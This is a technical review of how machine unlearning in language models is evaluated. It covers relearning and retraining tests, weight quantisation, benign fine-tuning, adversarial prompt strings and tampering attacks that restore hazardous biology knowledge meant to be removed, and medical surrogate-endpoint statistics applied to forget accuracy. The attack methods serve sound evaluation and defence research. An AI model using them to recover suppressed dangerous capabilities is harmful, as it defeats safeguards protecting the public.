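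Changing the activations and watching the model's answers avoids part of this problem, but it can introduce another. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers that had to forget one category, such as birds. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features, to find features specific to the category. For each one, they changed the unlearned model's value using

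new value = unlearned value + 10 × (original value − unlearned value)

With eight of the 12 methods, accuracy on the forgotten category, which had often been zero, rose above 80 percent at one or more layers on both sets of images. Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods suppress information without deleting it.

The problem is that the restored values come from the original model, which still recognises birds. The formula also overshoots, so a feature that was 2 in the original and 0.5 after unlearning becomes 15.5. One of the eight methods was a control, which the researchers had retrained from the pretrained model without any pictures in the forgotten category. Restoring the features raised its accuracy on birds from zero to between 96 and nearly 100 percent.

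Jang and colleagues suggest that the control kept features from pretraining, which is plausible, but the test itself may have supplied the missing features. In either case, a high restoration rate doesn't distinguish unlearning from retraining without the data. A low rate is also ambiguous. The rate for EU-K, which resets some of the layers, stayed at zero throughout, which may mean that the features were gone or only that the later layers could no longer use them.

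### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining

In TOFU, a model learns the facts shortly before unlearning begins, whereas it usually learns a dangerous capability during pretraining, alongside everything else. Chew and colleagues reported a direct comparison of the two cases in October 2026. They matched real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones, then fine-tuned two models on the invented ones. When they ran NPO on both kinds with the same settings, accuracy on the invented facts collapsed during the first pass through the forget set, while accuracy on the real ones declined much more slowly. The same pattern held on average across eight methods, with a smaller gap.

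One reason is that undoing the fine-tuning returns the model to a state in which it never knew the invented facts, at no cost to anything else. Pretrained facts have no such earlier state to return to. Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, forgetting them must damage other knowledge by at least

μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

where γ is how far the score on the target has to fall, and K is the most that score can change for each unit of movement in the weights. μ measures how sharply other knowledge suffers as the weights move, and ε₀ limits how much it could improve instead. If K is 1, μ is 2 and ε₀ is 0.1, a required fall of 0.5 costs at least 0.2, and a fall of 1 costs at least 0.9. The proof assumes that moving the weights harms other knowledge, which is most of what it sets out to show, and the researchers acknowledge that this assumption is strong. The experiments are more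 convincing than the theorem.

Two other problems can make a method look better than it is. Many benchmarks for models that take images test forgetting on the same examples used for unlearning. Chew and colleagues found that models sometimes did noticeably better on new pictures of things they had supposedly forgotten. How methods ranked also depended on their settings. RMU clearly beat another method at one learning rate (the size of each training step) but lost to it by a wide margin at a rate five times higher.

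The comparison used two models that accept images, and trained only a small set of added weights. Still, the explanation doesn't depend on images, so success on TOFU probably overstates how well a method would remove knowledge from pretraining. WMDP avoids this problem because its questions cover knowledge from pretraining. But a control model that never saw the facts is easy to get only when the facts are invented. For WMDP, it would require pretraining another model on filtered data.

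## Retraining tests and the difference between recovering and reteaching

Further training often brings back the answers that a model lost in unlearning. The training may have recovered knowledge the model still had, or it may have taught the knowledge again, as it would have taught any model. Only recovery is evidence that the unlearning failed.

### Relearning speed

How quickly a model relearns means little without a baseline, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) provides. A model unlearned with RMU needed at most 50 training steps to match a model that had never been unlearned, while a model pretrained without the forgotten material needed 350. The 50 steps included 13 million tokens of that material, which might have looked like a lot of teaching without the baseline.

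Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because some defences are designed to slow relearning. The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) tries to maximise the time relearning takes under gradient descent, the simplest training rule. When the researchers retrained an image generator with Adam, a more common rule, their method resisted relearning about as poorly as the other methods.

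A badly chosen test can also make every method look successful. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), retraining with one simple rule recovered nothing from any model. Training on the forgotten examples together with retained ones recovered the most, while paraphrases and other indirect substitutes recovered far less. Because the strongest test trains on the forgotten examples themselves, it is also the most likely to reteach them.

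Testing on questions left out of the retraining data helps distinguish recovering knowledge from reteaching it. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions and tested them on 255 others. None of the unlearning methods withstood retraining once the researchers had tried enough learning rates. At rates below one millionth, training never converged within 510 steps, so a narrower search could have missed the recovery. But this test only works if the retraining questions don't give away the answers to the test questions, and WMDP contains near-duplicates.

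### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger designed a test in which the retraining should not supply the answers. It uses facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that *Pac-Man* came out in 1980. The researchers split the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and apply unlearning to both. They then train the model on T and test it on V. If the *Pac-Man* fact is in T and the Juan Carlos fact is in V, learning the first doesn't help the model work out the second. A model that can give the year he became king after this training must therefore have already had it in its weights.

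Training on T can still help with V if unlearning taught the model a general habit, such as scrambling its processing whenever a question asks for a date. Learning to answer T would then undo the habit for V as well. If unlearning had deleted the facts, the same training would restore T but not V.

The researchers applied the test to four datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Where the model learned it |
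|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, with different subjects in T and V | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions with near-duplicates removed | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning |

Each dataset had five splits of 157 facts. Four splits (628 facts) served as T and the fifth as V, and the researchers ran each test twice with different choices of V. They mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, because a model that has lost a fact should have lost it in every format. In the main results, unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5 percent.

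The measure is

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) / (original model's accuracy on V after retraining)

The original and unlearned models get the same retraining, so anything it teaches about the test format should help both. Suppose the original model then scores 80 percent and the unlearned one 72 percent. The recovery rate is 72/80, or 90 percent. If the questions have four options, a model with no knowledge left would score 25 percent by guessing, so its recovery rate would be 31 percent rather than zero. Counting only accuracy above guessing, the unlearned model recovered 47 of 55 points, or 85 percent.

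For facts learned in pretraining, Deeb and Roger found recovery rates of at least 88 percent with all three methods. The sampling error on each accuracy is at most about 5.5 percentage points, too small to change the conclusion. Even when they strengthened RMU on the Years dataset until the model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25 percent, retraining still brought back most of the unlearned dates.

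For the invented birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, however, the recovery rate was high only for RMU. It was below 35 percent for gradient difference and training on incorrect answers. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy on V after the same training. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, those two methods left little knowledge of them that the test could detect. This fits the later finding by Chew and colleagues that fine-tuned facts are easier to unlearn than pretrained ones. The low rates also show that the test doesn't produce high recovery rates regardless of what the model contains.

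If retraining fails to recover V, the model may still be hiding each fact separately, so that exposing one doesn't expose the others. To test a harder case, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. The model also had to keep answering questions about other invented people, which made it less likely to hide all birthdays. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35 percent after unlearning and 83 percent after retraining on T. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test might still fail if facts are hidden in entirely different parts of the network.

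They also tried RepNoise, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult by adding noise to a model's internal representations. After a long search over learning rates and training lengths, they found that retraining the defended model on T produced accuracy as good as fine-tuning the original model.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that adding a technique called MCU to an unlearning method lowered the model's accuracy, after retraining, on the material it was meant to forget. The paper compares versions of the model that had the same accuracy on this material before retraining, because the size of the rise can be misleading when the starting points differ. A model that goes from 30 to 60 percent gains more than one that goes from 50 to 65, but ends up knowing less.

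### Hidden links between facts

The test fails if the retraining set T gives away answers to the held-out set V. The original WMDP would have had this problem. For example, two of its questions ask for the main purpose of the same file in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee. Deeb and Roger removed close matches and questions that tested the same skill, which left 785 of roughly 3,260 questions.

Invented data can have hidden links too. An early version of the birthdays dataset accidentally included a few names more than once, with different birth years. With that version, retraining on T recovered the birthdays after unlearning by any of the three methods. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two of the methods. They don't explain why a few duplicates mattered so much, which is puzzling because a conflicting birth year should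 mislead the model.

The model that had never seen the birthdays provides a direct check that T doesn't teach V. The researchers couldn't run this check on the other datasets because the model had seen those facts in pretraining. For those datasets, the claim that T and V are independent depends on how well the researchers sorted and filtered the questions.

### The objection that tests inject information

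Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that retraining tests can teach a model new information even when the training facts look unrelated to the tested ones. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, although it had no earlier knowledge of these invented authors to recover.

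They blame accidental patterns in the data. If the right option were usually the most detailed one, for example, a model could learn to pick it without knowing anything about the author. The dataset has ten questions per author, so the model may also have inferred some answers from other questions about the same author, unless the split kept each author's questions together. Either problem would make a retraining test unreliable.

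Their argument about prompts is less convincing. It concerns an attack in which a computer searches for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before a question, gets an unlearned model to answer correctly. In earlier work by Łucki and colleagues, this raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55 percent. Feng and colleagues compare the information the string can hold with the information in the answers:

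string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

answers: 1,300 × 0.55 × log₂ 4 ≈ 1,430 bits

Here 32,000 is roughly the number of different tokens, 1,300 the number of questions and 4 the number of options. The string is long enough to contain the answers, but it may not contain them. The search used fewer than ten questions, so it had no obvious way to find the answers to the rest.

To show that injection can happen, they trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the biology questions, then used seven of the questions to find a string that worked on this copy. The same string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. The string may have carried knowledge from the trained copy, but it may also have helped the original model use biology it already knew. Finding a string without the trained copy would help separate these explanations.

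The answer format also affected the scores. With the attack string, the unlearned model scored 53.9 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but only 26.3 percent when it had to produce the answer's text. Retraining similarly restored the ability to choose the right letter more than the ability to identify the right text, especially after NPO. This gap shows that multiple-choice accuracy can overstate how much help a user would get. It doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a model needs some information about the answers to choose the right letters that often.

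Feng and colleagues propose that a test should inject as little information as possible and cover the ways people will use the model. They suggest giving every attacker a stated "injection budget" and reporting results in several answer formats.

The objection is strongest against studies that retrain on the forgotten material without a control. It also weakens the WMDP result in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, because 1,020 training questions could teach both patterns and related facts.

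Deeb and Roger's main result mostly holds up. Their 628 training questions could also have taught patterns, and they had no control for pretrained facts. But to explain the result, those patterns would have had to bring a model that had never learned the facts to nearly the original's accuracy on three quite different datasets. With the birthdays, the same amount of training brought such a model barely above guessing. The objection about format does apply, because the test used multiple-choice questions and so doesn't show that the model could write out the recovered facts unprompted.

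A result that Feng and colleagues cite themselves also holds up. Łucki and colleagues took an RMU model that scored 29.9 percent on WMDP's biology questions and trained it on five samples from the retain set. Its accuracy rose to 62.4 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. Five samples of other material could hardly have taught the model the answers to about 400 more questions.

### Rounding the weights

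Qian and colleagues recovered unlearned answers by rounding a model's weights, which needs no training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, had already shown that this rounding, called quantisation, can undo unlearning, and explained why. With N bits, a weight w becomes

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight in a block is 200, the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 3 to 8. At 4 bits both values round to 0, so the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 3.1 and 7.8, so most of the change remains.

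Unlearning tends to make small changes because developers want to protect the model's other abilities. The learning rates in three popular benchmarks were at most 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 when Meta trained Llama 3 8B.

In one experiment, researchers tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter novels, which it had learned by fine-tuning. The table shows how much the model's continuations of passages overlap with the real text, where 100 is a perfect match. Each unlearning method included an extra term to protect other knowledge, either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set.

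| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO with penalty | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Rounding didn't raise the score of the retrained model, which is the control. Three of the four unlearned models started near or below the control's score, and rounding brought them most of the way back to the original model's score. The fourth ended only slightly above the control on this measure.

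Zhang and colleagues report that, across methods that protected other knowledge, models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge targeted for removal at full precision and 83 percent at 4 bits. Those averages probably overstate the recovery, because they appear to be shares of the original model's score, without the control's score subtracted. On questions about the novels, the control scored 24.1 at 4 bits and the original only 36.8, so the control would seem to have kept about two thirds of the knowledge even though it had never read them. The word-for-word scores in the table are clearer evidence.

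Newer unlearning methods resist rounding better. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits on either WMDP or MUSE, the benchmark that includes the Harry Potter test. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports much less recovery on MUSE. But a developer can pass the rounding test by moving the weights further, whether or not the knowledge is removed. Zhang and colleagues moved them further by using a higher learning rate on selected parts of the network. With NPO and retain training, the word-for-word score was then zero even at 4 bits.

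### Harmless data with the same sentence structure

Ordinary fine-tuning can also bring back forgotten facts when the new data don't contain them. In experiments with an earlier benchmark, BLUR, this "benign relearning" was strongest when the data were on the same topic as the forgotten material. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that those experiments had used more training steps for some datasets than for others. When they allowed every dataset the same number of steps and took the best result for each, most of the advantage of same-topic data disappeared. For facts about Harry Potter, meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about him.

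They suspected that sentence structure mattered more, and tested this on a Llama-2 model that had unlearned ten of the invented authors in TOFU. The target questions gave details such as a birthplace and date of birth, and asked for the author's full name. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, and the other contained questions asking for different authors' full names, worded much like the target questions.

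In one comparison, the first set, which contained the forgotten names, restored none of them at any of the four points measured. The second set, which did not contain the names, restored 20 percent of them after 11 steps and 80 percent after 23. There were only about ten names to recover, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is large.

Yoon and colleagues also trained a control model on each set. The control had never seen the ten authors, and it produced none of the names. Retraining on the second set therefore recovered knowledge that was still in the unlearned model. This is better evidence than most retraining studies offer, although it concerns facts learned through fine-tuning.

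Unlearning had suppressed the standard opening, "The full name of the author is", more than the name itself. This resembles the finding that refusal training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Given the opening, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90 percent of the time. Training on other authors' names restores the opening, and the model then supplies the forgotten name. Rewording the questions in many ways before unlearning largely prevented this. After 50 steps of such unlearning, the names did not return during retraining.

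The evidence for pretrained knowledge is weaker. After a model unlearned ten facts about Harry Potter, retraining it on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday, brought its scores back to around their original level and sometimes above it. GPT-4o graded how well each response answered the question, so some of the gain may have come from practice at answering questions. The experiment had no control model that had never been trained on text about Harry Potter.

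In another test, the forgotten text was a biochemistry article. The researchers kept the structure of its sentences but replaced the important words with unrelated ones, so that enzymes became "caravans". Training on this nonsense almost fully restored the model's answers about the original article. Training on nonsense questions in the same format as the test questions restored much less, so practice with the format probably doesn't explain the recovery. However, the test had only five questions.

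Retraining on harmless data doesn't always undo unlearning so well. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that retraining on material related to the forgotten subject undid more unlearning than fine-tuning on unrelated tasks such as school mathematics.

### Unrelated training in small networks

Nobody can look at the weights of a large model and see whether a fact is there. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks small enough to inspect this way. Each network learned to recognise several combinations of inputs, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The researchers made it stop recognising one combination while still recognising the others, then trained it only on the others. They counted the forgotten combination as recovered if the network detected it at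 least 80 percent of the time within 60 rounds of training.

When the combinations had no inputs in common, this unrelated training restored the forgotten combination in 46 percent of networks that had unlearned it by gradient ascent. It did so in 83 percent of those that had unlearned it with a task vector, a method that measures how training on a concept changes the weights and then applies the opposite change. When some combinations shared inputs, the figures rose to 83 percent for gradient ascent and 100 percent for task vectors.

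A third method trained a new network from random weights to imitate the old one on everything except the target. Training on unrelated data restored the target in none of these networks when inputs were separate, and in 6 percent when they were shared. These networks act as a control because they almost never recovered the target, which suggests that the unrelated data did not teach it. Their weights also barely resembled the original network's, while the other two methods left the weights nearly unchanged.

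Kodama and colleagues then asked whether retraining had jostled the weights at random or reversed the unlearning. For each neuron and combination, they compared the change during retraining, d_f, with the difference between the unlearned and original weights, d₀:

parallel fraction = (length of the part of d_f along d₀) / (length of d_f)

A value of 1 means the weights moved entirely along the line of the original erasure. The combinations had four to eight inputs, so random movement would average about 0.3 to 0.4. After task-vector unlearning, the average with unrelated data was between 0.96 and 1.00. After gradient ascent, it was 0.98 or 0.99 for the forgotten combination, though as low as 0.77 for others. The fraction is the same whether the weights move back towards the original or further away, but the return of the forgotten combination indicates that they moved back.

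This probably happens because a network stores different things in overlapping weights, so erasing one slightly damages the others, and repairing the others reverses the erasure. It is not yet known whether this also happens in large language models, but the rounding results show that some unlearning methods also leave those models' weights very close to the original.

Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, found a similar process in knowledge graph embeddings, which represent people, places and other entities as lists of numbers used to rank possible facts. Deleting a fact changes the numbers for the entities involved, which makes the model worse at other facts about them. Later training on true facts repairs that damage but also brings the deleted fact back.

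Facts in such a graph also predict one another, so even a model that never saw the deleted facts may come to infer some of them during the same training. Fazel and colleagues therefore subtract that model's gain:

leakage = (unlearned model's gain on the deleted facts) − (retrained model's gain on them)

If the unlearned model's score on the deleted facts rises from 5 to 25 and the retrained model's rises from 5 to 12, the leakage is 13 points. Comparing the two models makes a retraining test possible for facts that aren't independent, but it requires a retrained model. On one standard graph, a model unlearned with a method called GraphDPO initially ranked the deleted facts nearly as low as the retrained model did. After further training on true facts, its leakage was about as large as the drop that unlearning had originally achieved.

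## How well surrogate scores predict recovered capability

Many unlearned models recover most of the accuracy they lost, but a low forget accuracy would still be useful if models with lower scores recovered less. Medical statisticians have several methods for checking whether a surrogate predicts a target outcome, which need both measures for multiple treatments. For unlearning, the best source of such data is one large experiment.

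### Eight unlearning methods on one model

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight methods to try to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight copies of the model during each method's training and added one published model, making 65 in total. They then attacked each one in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six were tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or internal activations. Two disturbed the activations, one deleted weights, one fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text and two fine-tuned it on biology papers.

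The surrogate endpoint here is forget accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The target outcome is the capability that remains in the model, and the best available measure of it is accuracy after the most effective tampering attack. The two can be combined into a durable share, the part of the drop in forget accuracy that survives the attack:

durable share = (original accuracy − accuracy after tampering) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

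The original model scored 0.70. Representation rerouting (RR), which trains a model to divert its activations on hazardous text, cut the score to 0.26. Tampering then raised it to 0.66. Only 0.04 of the 0.44 drop remained, so the durable share is about 9 percent.

The table gives results for each method's best copy, which Che and colleagues chose by weighing the drop in forget accuracy against the damage to other abilities. The "long answers" column gives scores, from 0 to 1, on a test that depends on fluent writing.

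| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | Long answers | Durable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 | – |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 7% |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 30% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 16% |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 12% |
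| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 | −2% |
| RR | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 9% |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 81% |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 15% |

ELM's share is slightly negative because its model ended up a point above the original. The original also reached 0.71 under the same attacks, and ELM's share is zero when measured against that figure.

TAR is the exception, but its model could barely write coherent text, so Che and colleagues consider its resistance to tampering unremarkable. That damage can't be the whole explanation, because gradient difference damaged the model's writing just as badly, and tampering still brought the model's accuracy back to 0.67.

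The experiment had no control model that had never been trained on the material, and some of the attacks trained on biology papers, so part of the recovery may be reteaching. Reteaching is unlikely to explain much of it, because all the fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 weight updates, and a single update on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

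### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, the central requirement is that the surrogate captures everything the treatment does to the outcome. Once we know a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment they received shouldn't change our prediction:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

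A surrogate has to predict the outcome, since otherwise a random number could pass as one. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, list the four things researchers check in practice: that the treatment affects the surrogate, that it affects the outcome, that the surrogate affects the outcome, and that all of the treatment's effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate.

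A model's forget accuracy does not reliably predict how much capability tampering will recover. RR and TAR left the model with nearly the same score, 0.26 and 0.28, but tampering raised one to 0.66 and the other to only 0.36. Recovery therefore depends on something that forget accuracy doesn't capture.

Prentice's requirement is all or nothing, and later statisticians wanted to know how much of the effect a surrogate captures. The proportion of treatment effect explained is

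proportion explained = (β − β_S) / β

where β is the treatment's effect on the outcome, and β_S is the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate. In the simple linear model that Bujkiewicz and colleagues use, the difference β − β_S is the treatment's effect on the surrogate multiplied by how much the outcome changes for each unit of the surrogate. Suppose a drug lowers the surrogate by 4 units, each worth 2 points of risk, and lowers risk by 10 points altogether. The surrogate explains 8 of the 10 points, or 80 percent.

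Despite its name, this isn't a true proportion, because it can exceed 100 percent. If the drug had the same 8-point benefit through the surrogate but added 5 points of risk by another route, the total benefit would be 3 points and the surrogate would "explain" 267 percent of it. The figure also becomes unstable when the total effect is close to zero. That makes it nearly useless for unlearning, because most of the methods in the table had almost no lasting effect.

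### The same subject under two treatments

A subtler problem with Prentice's criterion is that it compares patients who have the same surrogate value after treatment but may differ in other ways. Patients with few extra heartbeats on placebo had few to begin with, while those with few on a drug may include people whose hearts are much worse.

Principal stratification, which Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin introduced in 2002, compares the same patients under both treatments. Each patient has two potential surrogate values, one for each treatment, and two potential outcomes. For some patients, the surrogate would be the same under either treatment. If the treatment can affect the outcome only by changing the surrogate, it should not affect these patients' outcomes. A surrogate that meets this condition is called a principal surrogate.

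Medical researchers can't directly observe who these patients are, because each person gets only one treatment and nobody sees how they would have done on the other, so researchers have to rely on assumptions. A developer can avoid those assumptions by copying a model and treating each copy differently.

Two rows of the table amount to such a test. The same Llama model had a surrogate score of 0.26 after both RMU and RR, but tampering restored its accuracy to 0.57 in one case and 0.66 in the other. This comparison is cleaner than the one between RR and TAR because both models could still write well. If each score comes from all of the roughly 1,300 biology questions, the standard error of the 9-point difference is about 2 points. That covers only chance in the choice of questions, and another training run with the same method might also have given a somewhat different result.

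### Effects across many treatments

Passing these tests is neither necessary nor sufficient for a surrogate to be useful. Schultzberg (2026) proves this with two constructed examples in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, was studying when a company can release a change to an AI product based on automated tests, without first trying it on users, and borrowed the method from drug trials.

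In one example, the outcome within each trial depends only on the surrogate, so Prentice's criterion holds exactly. But the outcome rises with the surrogate in half of the trials and falls with it in the other half, so you can't predict whether a new treatment helps from how far it raises the surrogate. In the other example, each treatment's average effect on the surrogate equals its average effect on the outcome, so knowing one gives the other. But individual surrogate readings are noisy, so also knowing the treatment improves predictions for individuals. Prentice's criterion therefore fails, even though the surrogate is ideal for choosing between treatments.

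Anyone deciding whether to approve a treatment needs to know the trial-level association, which is how effects on the surrogate relate to effects on the outcome across many treatments. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* (Kemp and Prasad, 2017) describes the usual calculation. Researchers plot each randomised trial as one point, with the effect on the outcome against the effect on the surrogate, and fit a straight line. The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line accounts for none of the variation.

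The two levels can also give different results in real trials. *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials* found a moderate association between how long patients' cancer took to progress and how long they lived, but no significant evidence that treatments' effects on progression could substitute for their effects on survival. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* (2026), a grading scheme for cancer surrogates, gives up to 8 points for association between treatment effects and only up to 2 for association across individual patients.

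### The record of cancer surrogates

How high the association should be is a matter of judgement. Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG) has published cut-offs for the correlation r. It regards a surrogate as valid if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for r is at least 0.85, and as invalid if the upper end is 0.7 or less. Kemp and Prasad call these values arbitrary but useful. When r is 0.7, R² is 0.49, which leaves 51 percent of the variation in survival effects unexplained.

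Some surrogates meet the standard, but most don't. In 15 trials of drugs given after surgery for colon cancer, effects on survival without a relapse predicted effects on overall survival with an R² of 0.9. But a review of cancer research identified 65 pairings of a surrogate with survival, and 52 percent had a correlation of 0.7 or less. Only 23 percent reached 0.85, even though the review was more lenient than the German rule because it used the estimate itself instead of its confidence interval. *Overall Survival Benefits of Cancer Drugs Approved in China* later reported similar figures. It found published correlations for 38 uses of drugs that had no documented survival benefit, and 55 percent were low and 26 percent high.

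These percentages are based on incomplete data. Only five of the 36 studies behind the review of 65 pairings included a search for all relevant trials, published or not. Those five searches found 684 trials, and the necessary data were available for 352 of them.

For the eight unlearning methods, the effect on the surrogate is how far forget accuracy falls from 0.70 after unlearning, and the effect on the outcome is how far below 0.70 it remains after tampering. The correlation between them is about −0.16, which gives an R² of 0.02. Methods that lowered forget accuracy more did not leave less capability to recover. They left slightly more, but the correlation is too weak to be evidence of a real tendency.

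Che and colleagues also calculate an "unlearning score", which subtracts the loss of general ability from the drop in forget accuracy and scales the result so that 1 is ideal. This score predicts the lasting drop no better, with a correlation of about −0.62 across the eight methods and 0.08 without TAR. RR and ELM have the highest scores, 0.96 and 0.95, but RR kept 9 percent of its reduction in forget accuracy and ELM kept none.

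### The surrogate threshold effect

A surrogate that is only moderately associated with the outcome may still be informative when a treatment changes it a lot. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest treatment effect on the surrogate that lets researchers predict, at a stated confidence level, that the treatment also affects the outcome.

*Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* calculated one for advanced prostate cancer. The surrogate was the time until a scan showed the cancer growing or the patient died. An analysis of 11 trials with 9,927 patients produced the line

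log(HR for death) = −0.041 + 0.334 × log(HR for progression)

The hazard ratio (HR) is the rate of an event on the new treatment divided by the rate on the old one. A drug that halves the rate of progression has a predicted hazard ratio for death of about 0.76, a 24 percent reduction in the rate of death. The R² was 0.61. The threshold was a hazard ratio for progression of 0.85, so a drug had to cut the rate of progression by at least 15 percent before the researchers could predict that it would extend life.

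Kemp and Prasad point out that nobody knows in advance how large an effect will be enough, so researchers may try many thresholds until one seems to work by chance.

For the unlearning methods there is no threshold, because the best-fitting line slopes slightly downwards. Even a fall to chance level would not predict lasting removal. Schultzberg found much the same with better data, from 183 tests in which a news site showed readers different headlines for the same article. A language model rated how clearly each headline described its article, and the outcome was how many people clicked. After a correction for noise, R² was 0.023, and the estimated threshold was an improvement of 134 points on a 100-point scale. A poor result was likely because clarity and clicks are different things, but the method did correctly reject a poor surrogate.

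### How far eight points can be trusted

With only eight methods, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of −0.16 is wide, from about −0.78 to 0.62. The upper end is below 0.7, so forget accuracy is an invalid surrogate under the German rule, strictly applied. But the calculation assumes that no point lies far from the others, and TAR does. Without TAR, the correlation is about −0.30, which is no better evidence for the surrogate.

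Another check, which Bujkiewicz and colleagues recommend, is to hide the outcome of one trial at a time and predict it from the rest. When TAR's outcome is hidden, the results from the other seven methods predict a lasting drop of about 5 points. The actual drop was 34 points, although TAR's forget accuracy does not distinguish it from the other methods.

All the models also came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the result may not hold for others.

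The most serious objection to the weak correlation is that the scores hardly vary. They run from 0.24 to 0.32, where guessing gives 0.25, partly because Che and colleagues picked each method's best copy. A correlation over such a narrow range can be close to zero even if the relationship is strong over a wider one, and the relationship almost certainly is stronger over a wider range here. A model that still answers 60 percent of the questions correctly after unlearning plainly hasn't lost the knowledge, so a high forget accuracy is good evidence that unlearning failed, even without an attack. The weak correlation concerns scores near chance, which don't distinguish methods that removed something from methods that removed almost nothing. Those scores still matter most, because they are the ones developers report when they say a method works.

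More data would help, but results from different papers are hard to pool. Cancer researchers can combine dozens of trials because death means the same thing in all of them, but Hossain and colleagues found that studies of tamper resistance differ in their attacks, their measures and what they assume an attacker can do.

### Noise and biased judges

Random error makes a surrogate look worse than it is. Each trial only estimates its two effects, and error in either one scatters the points around the line. Schultzberg gives the size of the distortion:

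observed R² = κ_S × κ_Y × true R²

κ_S is the share of the variation in measured surrogate effects that reflects real differences between treatments, and κ_Y is the same share for the outcome. In Schultzberg's example, 80 percent of the variation in the surrogate is real, but only 50 percent of the variation in the outcome is. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.49. Researchers who know the size of the errors can subtract them before calculating R².

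Noise from the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the poor result in unlearning. With 1,300 questions, each forget accuracy has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The eight scores have a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so roughly 80 percent of their variation is real, and for the lasting drops the share is close to 100 percent. Correcting for this noise raises R² only from 0.02 to 0.03. Differences between training runs would add more noise, but the eight copies of each model came from the same run, so the experiment can't show how much.

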